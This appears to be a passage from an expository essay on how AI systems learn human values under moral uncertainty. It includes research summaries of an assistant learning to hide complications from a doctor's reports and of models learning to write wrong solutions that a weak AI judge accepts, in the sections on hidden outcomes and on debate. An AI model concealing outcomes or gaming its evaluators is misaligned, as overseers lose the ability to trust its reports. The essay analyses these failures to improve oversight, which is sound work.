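Suppose three doctors try to predict whether the next patient will recover on a new drug. The first has a uniform prior over the recovery rate w. The second is optimistic and has the prior density 20w¹⁹. The third is certain that w is 95 per cent. The true rate is 60 per cent.

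| Recoveries so far | Uniform prior | Optimistic prior | Certain of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None observed | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 6 of 10 | 58% | 84% | 95% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 66% | 95% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 60% | 61% | 95% |

The optimistic doctor starts with the same prediction as the certain one but converges with the open-minded one, because both consider every recovery rate possible. Nielsen and Stewart stress that the condition has little to do with how close two opinions are. Two agents can satisfy it when one gives an event a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, but they violate it if one gives the event 0 and the other 0.000001.

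They also argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity. When there are infinitely many possibilities, an agent often has to give some of them probability zero, and no neutral standard determines which. If P shares its evidence with Q but absolute continuity fails, P must give permanent disagreement a positive probability. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, likewise prove that the condition is essentially necessary for merging. They also show that merging can fail even when the condition holds, under theories that do not require the probabilities of infinitely many separate events to add up to the probability of their union. Two different opinions can then agree about every finite record of observations, so all available data support them equally, just as people's answers support H1 and H3 equally.

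A finite amount of shared evidence can push rational people further apart. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two agents give a claim G probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. M is the claim that either G is true and a fair coin lands heads, or G is false and it lands tails. Before the toss, both agents give M a probability of 0.5. If they see the coin land heads, M is true exactly when G is, so their probabilities for M move to 0.1 and 0.9. In a 1979 experiment that Nielsen and Stewart cite, people with opposite views on whether the death penalty deters crime read the same conflicting studies and moved further apart. Polarization alone does not prove a failure of reasoning, although psychologists interpreted this result as one.

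### When people disagree about what counts as evidence

The theorem covers events that the evidence eventually settles. In the coin-tossing example in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, the agents come to agree about the remaining tosses, for instance about whether more than half will land heads. But a moral claim such as "the worst off should have priority" isn't a prediction about any patient, so an observation supports it only for someone who already has a view about how moral truth and observation are connected.

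Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, analyse people who share all their data but are unsure how to interpret it. Suppose a share s of careful, well-informed judges favours the worst-off patient. After enough judges, s is known almost exactly, and beliefs about the underlying question depend on how strongly each person expected that share under each hypothesis:

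odds of H2 over H1 = prior odds × f(s | H2) / f(s | H1)

Here f(s | H2) is the probability density a person gives to the share s if H2 is right. Suppose s turns out to be 70 per cent and three people start with even odds.

| View of the judges | f(s given H2) / f(s given H1) | Final probability of H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful judgment tracks what is right | 9 | 90% |
| It reflects upbringing, whatever is right | 1 | 50% |
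| It tends to go wrong on this kind of question | 1/4 | 20% |

A million more judges would make all three more certain that the share is 70 per cent. They would all predict the next judge's answer equally well, but their probabilities for H2 would stay at 90, 50 and 20 per cent. None of them has ruled out anything the others consider possible, so the merging theorem holds for everything they can observe.

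Even small differences of interpretation can prevent agreement. In another of Acemoglu and colleagues' examples, two people are almost sure that the signals are informative, but expect slightly different frequencies, say 70 and 72 per cent. Each assigns a tiny probability to the signals meaning nothing. If the frequency settles at 70 per cent, the first person becomes nearly certain of the truth, while the second concludes that the signals mean nothing and returns to their prior. Beforehand, each therefore expects to learn the truth and expects the other not to. If their priors for one of the hypotheses were 1/3 and 2/3, their final beliefs differ by at least 1/3, whatever the frequency.

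This fragility depends on how much probability people give to surprising frequencies. In the family of models that Acemoglu and colleagues examine most closely, disagreement persists if those probabilities are fairly generous, but fades if they fall off as fast as in a normal distribution. They also show that beliefs can stay close for a long time before they separate, so a period of consensus may not last.

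Two newer models reach similar results in different ways. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen, 2025) shows that disagreement persists when people differ about how biased their information is. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) finds that public information can push people to opposite extremes on every issue at once. Moral disputes seem especially prone to such problems. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that people who disagree about values disagree partly about which facts matter, so facts cannot settle the dispute.

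An assistant that treats people's considered judgments as evidence of what is right needs a likelihood for those judgments, which its designer has to supply. That likelihood is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Two assistants with different assumptions would come to agree on what people will say but would still disagree about whom to treat.

### An unknown fact, several correct answers, or no fact

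Suppose people would still disagree about whether H1 or H2 is right after learning everything they could. The assistant's probability of 0.6 for H1 could then mean quite different things, depending on why they still disagree.

One of the rules may be correct even if nobody can establish which. Moral realists believe in moral facts that do not depend on what people think, but they are reluctant to say that those facts are unknowable. David Wiggins held that people would agree on a true moral claim under favourable circumstances. A more modest realist can say that people can know some moral facts, and leave open whether they can know the most theoretical ones. On this reading, 0.6 is an ordinary degree of belief in a claim that is either true or false. If no obtainable evidence bears on that claim, the uncertainty is irreducible in the same way as the uncertainty between H1 and H3.

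Alternatively, both rules may be correct, each relative to different standards. One kind of relativist holds that "this is right" means roughly "my moral standards permit this", so a doctor who favours life-years and a doctor who favours the worst off can both speak truly. An assistant that knew each doctor's standards would have no uncertainty left. Its 0.6 could only be a guess about whose standards apply, or the share of people who hold them. Critics object that this treats a real dispute as a misunderstanding in which each doctor merely reports an outlook. Some relativists answer that the doctors' attitudes still conflict, even if their statements are compatible.

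There may also be no fact about which rule is better. Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies this to machines that learn values. A reward function places all outcomes in a single order, and if Berlin is right, no such order can represent human values completely. Better data would not help, because "there is no right weighting to know". A system can keep several objectives without weighting them, but it must select one policy when it acts. Spizzirri argues that it then has to use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person.

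The lack of a common measure does not by itself show that values have no correct order. Goodman (2021) explains in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that the philosopher Ruth Chang separates the two ideas. No unit measures both the pleasure of watching television and that of falling in love, yet few people would struggle to say which is better.

Chang herself argues for a gap in the order by applying the small-improvement test to the tastes of apple pie and lemon sorbet. Someone who has tried both may find neither tastier, and adding whipped cream may improve the pie without making it tastier than the sorbet, so the two were not tied. Ignorance does not explain the difficulty, because the person has tasted all the options and is the authority on their own enjoyment. Chang concludes that the desserts are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.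 She reserves "incomparable" for options that cannot be compared at all, although the word's broader sense also covers parity.

When options are on a par, Chang thinks a person can still choose rationally by committing to one of them, which creates a new reason to choose it. Goodman infers that a person's choice of pie does not reveal that they rate it at least as highly as the sorbet, and that people, not machines, should make such commitments. The dessert example is harder to extend to the hospital, because nobody has the same authority over how much a life-year matters as over how pie tastes to them. Ignorance could therefore still explain hard moral choices. Don Loeb and others have raised a further difficulty for realists who treat some moral questions as indeterminate. Competent people ought to notice when a question has no answer and hold back from confident opinions, but many of them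 are confident about the most disputed questions.

If two treatments are on a par, the probability that either is better than the other is zero, so assigning 0.5 to each would be a mistake. An assistant unsure whether there is a fact about which is better could assign, for example, 0.3 to "the first is better", 0.3 to "the second is better" and 0.4 to "neither is better".

### From impossibility theorems to uncertainty theorems

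The conflict can also arise within one person's principles. Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, a question that a drug policy reaching three centuries ahead could easily raise. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several theorems showing that attractive principles in this field contradict one another. One of the simplest uses four, which are easiest to follow with invented numbers:

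- W1 has a thousand people with a very high welfare of 100.
- W2 has the same thousand at 101, plus a million people at 1, which is just enough for a life worth living.
- W3 has as many people as W2, all at 2.
- W4 has the same number again, all at 3.

| Judgment | Principle |
|---|---|
| W2 is at least as good as W1 | Making everyone better off and adding lives worth living does not make things worse |
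| W3 is at least as good as W2 | Equality at a lower level can outweigh the loss to a few, if enough badly off people gain |
| W4 is better than W3 | With equal numbers and no inequality, higher welfare for all is better |
| W1 is at least as good as W4 | Some very happy population is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living |

The million stands for however many people the equality principle requires. Each judgment looks reasonable, but together they make W4 better than itself.

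Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that a machine making high-stakes decisions should be uncertain. He considers two ways it could be uncertain and proves a minimum amount of uncertainty for each.

In one version, the machine may leave some comparisons in the circle open, but it has to leave at least two open. If it accepts the first three judgments and leaves only the fourth comparison open, it must also accept that W4 is better than W1, because "better than" is transitive, and this contradicts the fourth judgment.

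In the other version, the machine assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgments, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25 per cent or more. For a circle of n + 1 judgments, the largest probability must be at least 1/(n + 1). Making some violations less likely makes others more likely. For example, if three of the four have a probability of 10 per cent each, the fourth must have a probability of at least 70 per cent.

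Only the first theorem is about incompleteness, and a machine could satisfy it while being certain that W1 and W4 are incomparable. The second assumes complete rankings, one of which may be correct but unknown, so its probabilities can be ordinary degrees of belief. But it does not require anyone to be uncertain. Someone who firmly rejects the fourth principle violates it with probability 1 and the others with probability 0, which is consistent with the theorem. Some philosophers do reject it, and accept that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than any very happy one. Eckersley rules this out for machines, arguing that it would be irresponsible to adopt one side while there is so little agreement. The result is an uncertainty theorem only when this ethical premise is added to the mathematics. Even then, the uncertainty may be reducible, since a convincing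 argument against one of the principles would remove it.

Learning from people does not avoid the problem, because their answers will reflect the same principles. Suppose each of the four comparisons gets the same number of answers, and 90 per cent of the answers to each follow the relevant principle. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model then gives all four populations the same reward, so it predicts an even split on every comparison, even though most people see a clear answer to each.

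### A permanent minimum for several moralities

Stuart Armstrong has proposed making uncertainty between moral theories permanent by having several plausible reward functions each keep a minimum probability, whatever the evidence. This core of moralities was meant for judging how bad it would be if the machine adopted the wrong theory, not for guiding the machine's decisions or training it.

Armstrong imagines two theories. A machine following one would create a trillion trillion people with superb lives, and a machine following the other would create a trillion people with even better lives. By each theory's standards, its own outcome might be a million times better than the other's, so choosing the wrong theory would be almost as bad as extinction. Both futures look very good to most people, and Armstrong would not accept a 99.9999 per cent risk of extinction to make sure the machine picked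 the better theory. He adds that people could come to hold many different values, so the theory they eventually adopt has no special status as a standard for judging the alternatives.

A minimum probability brings the assessment closer to that intuition. Suppose each theory scores its preferred outcome at 1,000,000, the other's at 1 and extinction at 0. If the first theory has all the probability, the second outcome is worth a millionth of the first. If the second theory keeps 10 per cent, the outcomes score about 900,000 and 100,000, so the second is worth a ninth of the first. The calculation assumes that the two theories' scores share a common scale, which is disputed.

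For a learner that follows Bayes' theorem, the minimum matters only for theories that evidence would otherwise eliminate. If H1 is right, answers about present-day patients cannot eliminate H3, so H3 doesn't need the minimum. H2 would need it, but keeping H2 despite the evidence means departing from Bayes' theorem.

One commenter on the proposal compared it with repeated choices between slot machines. A player who never stops trying a bad machine keeps losing at the same average rate, so total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An assistant that acted on H2 in 5 per cent of cases would make about 50 such choices in a thousand cases and 500 in ten thousand. If it instead maximised an average with weights of 0.95 on H1 and 0.05 on H2, H2 would change the decision only when more than 19 times as much was at stake under H2 as under H1, but those errors would never stop either.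 This is a strong objection to using the minimum to choose actions, but it does not apply to Armstrong's stated use, which is to assess errors.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, raised a related worry about another of Armstrong's ideas, a reward function with "fuzziness" that even complete knowledge of the universe and of human brains would not remove. Dai asked whether a machine with this reward function would waste astronomical resources on values that people might have had but do not. People could limit the waste if they could shut the machine down in time, but their safety would then depend mostly on that ability.

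Armstrong replied that a known loss may be worth accepting to avoid the risk of maximising the wrong thing, especially if each extra unit of resources adds less value than the last. The size of the loss depends heavily on that condition. Suppose a machine divides 10²⁰ units of resources equally among ten candidate values, only one of which is right. If value is proportional to resources, 90 per cent of it is lost. If value grows with the logarithm of resources, a tenth of the resources still gives 19/20 of the value, so only 5 per cent is lost. Dai's objection also depends on people having real values to fall short of. If the remaining disagreement has no correct answer, resources spent on the other candidates are not wasted in the same sense.

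### Learning values without a ground truth

Some theories of value learning use the outcome of a procedure instead of assuming a correct answer. That outcome depends on a starting point that no observation can show to be right.

In *The Pursuit of Happiness*, Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms hold that there is no fact about whether one person gains more from something than another does, and that people can only settle such comparisons by convention. Suppose two doctors, Alice and Bob, each need the same nurse. Each estimates a trade-off constant, which is the difference between Alice's best and worst outcomes divided by the same difference for Bob. Alice puts it at 4 and Bob at 0.5, and they take turns moving towards each other until they agree. If they settle on 2, Alice counts as having more at stake and gets the nurse, whereas Bob gets the nurse if they settle on 0.8. Observation can show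 which convention a group has reached, but there was no prior truth for the convention to match. The procedure protects only those who take part in it, so two people could use it to divide the proceeds of a robbery without considering the victim.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew addresses disagreement between one person's past, present and future selves. He proposes combining their beliefs and their values in a weighted average. Suppose a doctor's past, present and future selves rate restricting the weakening drug at 2, 5 and 9, and prescribing it freely at 8, 6 and 3. With equal weights, free prescription wins by 5.7 to 5.3. If the future self has half the weight and the others a quarter each, restriction wins by 6.25 to 5. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to past selves that made sacrifices for the present one, and to future selves that share more of its beliefs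 and hopes. These considerations guide the choice of weights but do not determine it, and waiting to find out what the future self values would not determine it either.

Abram Demski's approach is the only one of the three designed for machines. It uses quantilizers, systems that choose at random from the best few per cent of options instead of always taking the top one, which limits the harm from a slightly wrong measure of "best". People first specify several collections of question-answering systems they consider safe. Systems drawn from these collections propose new collections and new standards for judging them, and each standard is used to select the best members of another system's proposal. The process repeats in layers until a new layer no longer differs from the last.

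Narens and Skyrms aim for agreement and Pettigrew for a fair compromise, whereas Demski's procedure is meant to improve the judgments it starts from. But the only measure of improvement is the judgment of earlier layers. If one process began with people who favour life-years and another with people who favour the worst off, both could stop changing while their judgments still differed. Demski does not treat the stopping point as the truth about values, and people can add another layer whenever they have reason to revise it.

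## What can be learned about situations people cannot judge?

People often answer questions about cases they cannot judge. Sometimes they do not see what happened. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watching a video rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. Sometimes they see everything but cannot follow it, like a doctor who reads the full statistical analysis of a drug trial and misses an error in it. Sometimes they understand the case but have no settled view because they have never had to value anything like it. Many people, for example, have no settled view of what a life-year three centuries from now is worth.

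Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, draw a similar distinction, but their version of the last problem is milder. It concerns people who cannot express what they value as a number. Comparisons get around that difficulty as long as people's choices reflect their values, which isn't possible when someone has no settled view.

### When the evaluator does not see what happened

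People judge an action by what they believe it led to. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, build this into the Bradley-Terry model. Let G(s) be the return of a course of events s, and let B(s | o) be the probability that the evaluator gives to s after observing o. The believed return of o is the average

(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summed over all s,

and the evaluator's choice between two observations depends on the gap between their believed returns.

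Suppose the hospital assistant manages treatments and writes reports, which a doctor compares. If a report mentions no complication, either nothing went wrong, which is worth 10 to the doctor, or the assistant concealed a serious complication, which is worth −10. The doctor gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so a clean report has a believed return of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Another report describes a moderate complication, an outcome worth 5. The doctor prefers the clean report with probability 0.73.

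A learner that ignores the doctor's beliefs will score every clean report 1 point above the open one, so it will rank concealing a serious complication above admitting a moderate one, although the doctor would prefer the admission by 15 points. Lang and colleagues call this fault deceptive inflation. The incentive to conceal would disappear here if the doctor thought the probability of concealment was above 0.25, because the open report would then look better. But suspicion can also cause the opposite fault, overjustification. In one of their examples, a software assistant installs a package, and an empty log means that the installation succeeded. A user who suspects that the assistant skipped the job will teach it to produce long logs that the user would rather not read.

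Under fairly general conditions, deceptive inflation, overjustification or both are provably unavoidable. Suppose the same events always produce the same observations, one policy looks best to the evaluator but isn't, and another is best but doesn't look best. Then the policy that looks best must show at least one of these faults compared with the policy that is best.

A learner that knows the doctor's beliefs can avoid some of these mistakes, but the doctor's answers may still fit many reward functions. With the open report fixed at 5, the learner can infer from the answers only that the believed return of a clean report is 6.

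| Reward if nothing went wrong | Reward for a concealed complication | Believed return of a clean report | What a machine would prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 8 − 2 = 6 | That nothing goes wrong |
| 6 | 6 | 4.8 + 1.2 = 6 | Neither outcome |
| 5 | 10 | 4 + 2 = 6 | A concealed complication |

Adding any number t to the first reward and subtracting 4t from the second leaves the believed return unchanged, since 0.8t − 0.2 × 4t = 0. The general theorem says that a return function fits unlimited choices exactly when it has the form

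G + G′ + c,

where G is the true return function, c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. Its believed return is zero for everything the evaluator could observe, and it is itself a discounted sum of rewards for individual states. Unlike the ambiguity about states that nobody visits, this one can concern outcomes that happen every day out of sight.

G′ must be a sum of state rewards, and sometimes only zero meets that requirement. This is true in the example with the long logs, so choices there determine the return function up to a constant. In a companion example, where the assistant can hide error messages, a nonzero G′ is also possible. Lang and colleagues tested four versions of these examples with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary learning found the best policy in none of them, and learning that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute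 one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine the answer.

### What a model of the evaluator's beliefs can recover

Feedback becomes more informative when the evaluator's beliefs vary. Suppose an independent auditor vouches for some of the assistant's reports, and the doctor's confidence that nothing went wrong rises from 0.8 to 0.95 for those. The doctor's choices then imply a believed return of 9 for an audited clean report. If a is the reward when nothing went wrong and b the reward for a concealed complication, the learner has two equations:

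0.8a + 0.2b = 6
0.95a + 0.05b = 9

The only solution is a = 10 and b = −10, so the choices show how bad a concealed complication would be, even though the doctor has never knowingly seen one.

Lang and Forré generalise this idea. Evaluators of a complicated system don't assign probabilities to whole courses of events, so the model describes their beliefs as a list of features, such as the simplicity of a piece of code, each with a strength. The true return is the sum of the true feature strengths, each multiplied by how much the evaluator cares about that feature. The feedback uses the same weights but the strengths the evaluator believes are present. A learner that knows both sets of strengths can recover the return function if the true feature strengths of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator believed in at some point. Otherwise, the learner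 can't rule out some changes to the weights that would leave all the feedback the same but alter the true return for some courses of events.

In one example, a person rates four blocks of code and overlooks a security vulnerability in one of them. Since the person never believes that a vulnerability is present, any weight on vulnerabilities fits the ratings, including a large positive one. If the person also rates a fifth block and notices a vulnerability in it, that rating determines the weight. The earlier oversight then does no harm, because the learner has access to what the person believed about that block. The learner can therefore infer the weights even if evaluators often miss problems, as long as they sometimes recognise each kind. Prior knowledge about the weights can also reduce what the learner must infer from the ratings. If two features are known to always have opposite weights,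 the learner needs to learn only one of them.

All of this depends on knowing the evaluator's beliefs, which choices alone may not reveal. A trusting doctor who values an uneventful treatment at 6 would respond to unaudited reports the same way as the suspicious doctor who values it at 10. Lang and colleagues prove that if no ambiguity remains, small enough errors about beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. In the audit example, a learner that took the doctor's confidence to be 0.94 instead of 0.95 would infer rewards of 10.3 and −11.1. The guarantee weakens when the beliefs hardly vary. If the audit had raised the doctor's confidence only to 0.82 and the learner took it to be 0.81, the learner would infer 14 and −26.

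For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a large AI model. To represent the evaluator's beliefs, they would use either the same model, prompted to read like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier and less capable version of it. They call this step the most speculative part of the proposal and have not tested it.

Uncertainty caused by hidden outcomes is usually reducible. A hospital can pay an auditor to examine some of the patients and show the doctor what the reports left out. A single comparison between a report now known to have concealed something and an open report would then almost certainly show which is worse. The cost of inspection rises as systems do more work that people don't see. If the evidence of what happened no longer exists, the learner has to rely on a model of the doctor's beliefs.

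### When the evaluator cannot follow what they see

A doctor may have the full analysis of the drug trial and still be unable to find the mistake, in which case better records don't help. Assisted evaluation tries to replace the question the doctor cannot answer with smaller ones the doctor can. For example, an AI critic might point out that the analysis leaves out patients who dropped out early, which is easy to check once mentioned. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Proponents of debate hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

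Decomposition splits the question into parts, such as whether the two groups of patients were comparable and whether the conclusion follows from the figures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that this helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Some parts, such as how relevant a particular experiment is to the conclusion, may still be hard to judge, and experts may disagree about them.

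Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them, and chose again. Each AI debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements and answered questions, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. The groups started ten points apart, so the difference in improvement may overstate the advantage of debate. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast for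 disputed claims about COVID-19: accuracy rose by 6.9 per cent with debate and fell by 1.3 per cent with a single adviser.

An accuracy of 57.6 per cent is low, but a learner can combine many answers. If people answered yes-or-no questions with that accuracy and their errors were independent, each answer would provide about 0.047 nats of evidence, and about 150 answers would give odds of 1000 to 1. Weighted voting, which gives confident judges more influence, reached 65.3 per cent in Carro and colleagues' study. At that accuracy, about 36 independent group votes would give the same odds. If accuracy is below 50 per cent, a learner that assumes people are usually right becomes more certain of the wrong answer as it collects more answers.

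When AI models replaced the human judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

### Help that spreads the helper's mistakes

Assistance can also make people repeat the assistant's errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, some of which asked whether an AI had been deceptive or whether a plan was unsafe. Some raters worked alone, some saw three candidate answers with short reasons, and some worked through subtasks that an AI had set out. Committees of three were right 62.5 per cent of the time without help, 61.7 per cent with candidate answers and 64.5 per cent with subtasks.

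These totals are similar despite a large underlying shift. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had made the same kind of comparison for fact-checking, using sentences where the AI had low confidence in its verdict.

| Help that people received | Change in accuracy where the AI was right | Change where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers with reasons (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |
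| Subtasks (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 points | −14.4 points |
| Search results and quotations only (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 points | +2.5 points, within chance |

For a reward learner, the losses in the last column matter more than the totals. If every item had only two possible answers, then by Shi and colleagues' figures, an unaided committee's agreement with the AI would multiply the odds that the AI was right by about 1.2. Agreement from a committee given candidate answers would multiply them by only 1.05, because assisted people agree with the AI almost as readily when it is wrong as when it is right. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

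Decomposition left people with little to decide in this study. On one set of questions about cultures around the world, the AI had filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own. Jain and colleagues found that raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its reasoning together with its verdict. Quotations from sources helped raters where the AI was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong, but this benefit disappeared in a later round, after the raters had become better at the task. Showing one argument for each verdict, as in a short debate, made no measurable difference.

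The same weakness appears when developers use debate to train a model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic that argued against each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed 45 per cent of the gap. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time because its long arguments impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that players will probably exploit the judge in such ways unless developers restrict them.

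The researchers could detect the failures in these experiments because each one had an answer key, which questions about values usually lack. Assistance can help the doctor work out how many life-years a drug adds and who would receive them, which removes uncertainty that only looked like uncertainty about values. Once the doctor understands these facts, they still have to choose between life-years (H1) and the worst off (H2). People working with capable AI systems can reduce the factual uncertainty, but only if the argument eventually reaches something a person can check. This takes time and requires safeguards against persuasive errors.

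### When a case is unlike anything people have valued

Neither an auditor nor a debate can supply a view the doctor does not have. The assistant cannot work out the answer from familiar cases either, because they do not distinguish H1 from H3. Similarly, *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) shows that, for a class of statistical models, two models that agree on all observed cases are guaranteed to agree on new ones only if some structural assumption links the new cases to the old.

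Suppose the assistant can get reliable answers about patients up to thirty years in the future, and extrapolates from them to the drug that becomes less effective over time. As before, restricting the drug loses 100 life-years today and gains 150 in three hundred years.

| Assumed discount on future life-years | Weight after 30 years | Weight after 300 years | Net benefit of restricting the drug |
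|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent a year | 0.97 | 0.74 | +11 |
| 0.2 per cent a year | 0.94 | 0.55 | −18 |
| 0.2 per cent a year for 30 years, then none | 0.94 | 0.94 | +41 |

The first two assumptions differ by only three hundredths after thirty years but lead to opposite policies. Enough answers could tell them apart. The last two are identical for the next thirty years, so no answer about that period can distinguish them, and the recommendation depends on a designer's assumption about the shape of the curve.

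The assistant could also ask people directly about the distant future. They would probably answer, but if they have no settled view, their answers may depend on the wording or on whatever comes to mind. Asking repeatedly and letting people abstain could expose this problem but not solve it. Jain and colleagues argue that an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations unless it asks them. That is a good reason to ask, but asking can reveal a preference only if people have one or can form one. Whether a machine should defer to someone who doesn't know either is a separate question.

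People can easily judge some new cases once somebody points them out. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer co-written by Stuart Armstrong, explains this by treating most human concepts as bundles of features that usually occur together. Death once meant that the heart had stopped, because permanent unconsciousness and the decay of the brain always followed. Heart surgery then made it possible to stop the heart without the other two following. A police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Cases from before such surgery could not show whether people cared about the heart or the brain, but asking them about a single transplant patient could.

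In a real example from the video game CoinRun, researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it. The agents tended to ignore the coin and run to the right. Training levels with the coin elsewhere would have distinguished the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of running to the right. Ordinary people can reduce this sort of uncertainty with little effort, provided that somebody notices that the two features no longer coincide before the machine acts on the wrong one. Franklin and colleagues recommend extending a concept in the way that preserves as much of its meaning as possible, but they offer no way to measure this.

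### When the old value has no meaning in the new picture

A change in how a machine represents the world can leave its goal undefined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model of the world contains. Suppose a machine must keep a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it replaces classical physics with a quantum model that contains no well-defined atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything in its model.

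de Blanc's remedy is to translate. If U assigns a value to each state in the old model, and φ matches each new state to old ones, with probabilities where the match is unclear, then the value of a new state is the average of U over its matches. The method also looks for a translation in the opposite direction, and chooses the pair that lets each model predict the other's movements and observations as well as possible.

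In the test case, a machine models its world as a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can sense when it is at either end, but the places in between look alike. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best translation matches the ends to the ends, so the machine still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The new middle place corresponds about equally to the old second and third places. If the goal had been to stand in the third place, the new middle place would have a value of about 0.5 and the next place to the right a value of 1. The translation rule produces these values, which the original goal did not imply.

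de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and becomes impractical for large ones. Even in the corridor, the search found several different solutions, and the one reported was the best of ten runs. The rule also matches states by how they behave, which need not be what people care about.

The hospital could face such a crisis too. Suppose doctors learn to suspend a patient for fifty years without any experience or ageing, and then revive them. H1 counts life-years but does not specify whether these fifty count. It therefore splits into two hypotheses, one that includes them and one that does not, and every answer so far supports both equally. The designer's prior determines how H1's two-thirds probability is divided between them. If people form a stable view after living with the technology, their answers can reduce this uncertainty, but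 using those answers means postponing decisions until then.

The decision about how to use the drug that loses its power cannot wait in this way. Patients three centuries from now could say what a working drug is worth to them, but by then today's hospitals will have preserved it or used it up. Their answers also would not settle how much their life-years should have counted relative to ours.

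## Which question is worth asking when answers cannot separate the hypotheses?

The hospital assistant could ask doctors about patients whose claims seem evenly balanced, about clear-cut cases, or about people who will live centuries from now. Doctors have little time for this, so the assistant should ask the question it expects to learn most from. The usual measure in reward learning is information gain, the expected fall in the learner's entropy. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for instance, uses it to decide which two robot movements to show a person.

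Suppose for now that the assistant considers only H1 (life-years) and H2 (the worst off) and gives them equal probability, so its entropy is one bit. It asks about patients A and B, and the answer "A" has probability 0.8 under H1 and 0.2 under H2. Either answer raises the probability of one hypothesis to 0.8 and lowers the other to 0.2. This leaves 0.72 bits of entropy, so the information gain is 0.28 bits.

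Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, calculate the same quantity from the answers:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward function)

H stands for entropy. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward function, averaged over the candidates. In the example, the difference is again 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. The second calculation is much easier in practice, because a comparison has two possible answers while a reward function may have thousands of parameters. It also shows that a question is good when each candidate reward function predicts the answer confidently but the candidates disagree. Houlsby and colleagues therefore call their method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or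 BALD.

| Probability of "A" under H1 and H2 | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the reward were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 1 bit | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits | 0 |

The answers in the first four rows are equally hard to predict, but the first question provides 0.71 bits of information and the fourth provides none.

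### Rules that rate useless questions highly

A simpler rule is to drop the second term and ask the question whose answer is least predictable. Houlsby and colleagues trace this rule to problems where every measurement is equally noisy. The second term is then the same for every question, so dropping it does no harm. But people's choices are noisier in some cases than in others, so a learner that follows the rule keeps returning to contested questions, whose answers stay unpredictable however often it asks. An assistant that fitted one reward function to everybody would soon predict an almost even split on the most contested kidney pair in Boerstler and colleagues' study, and under this rule it would keep asking about that pair.

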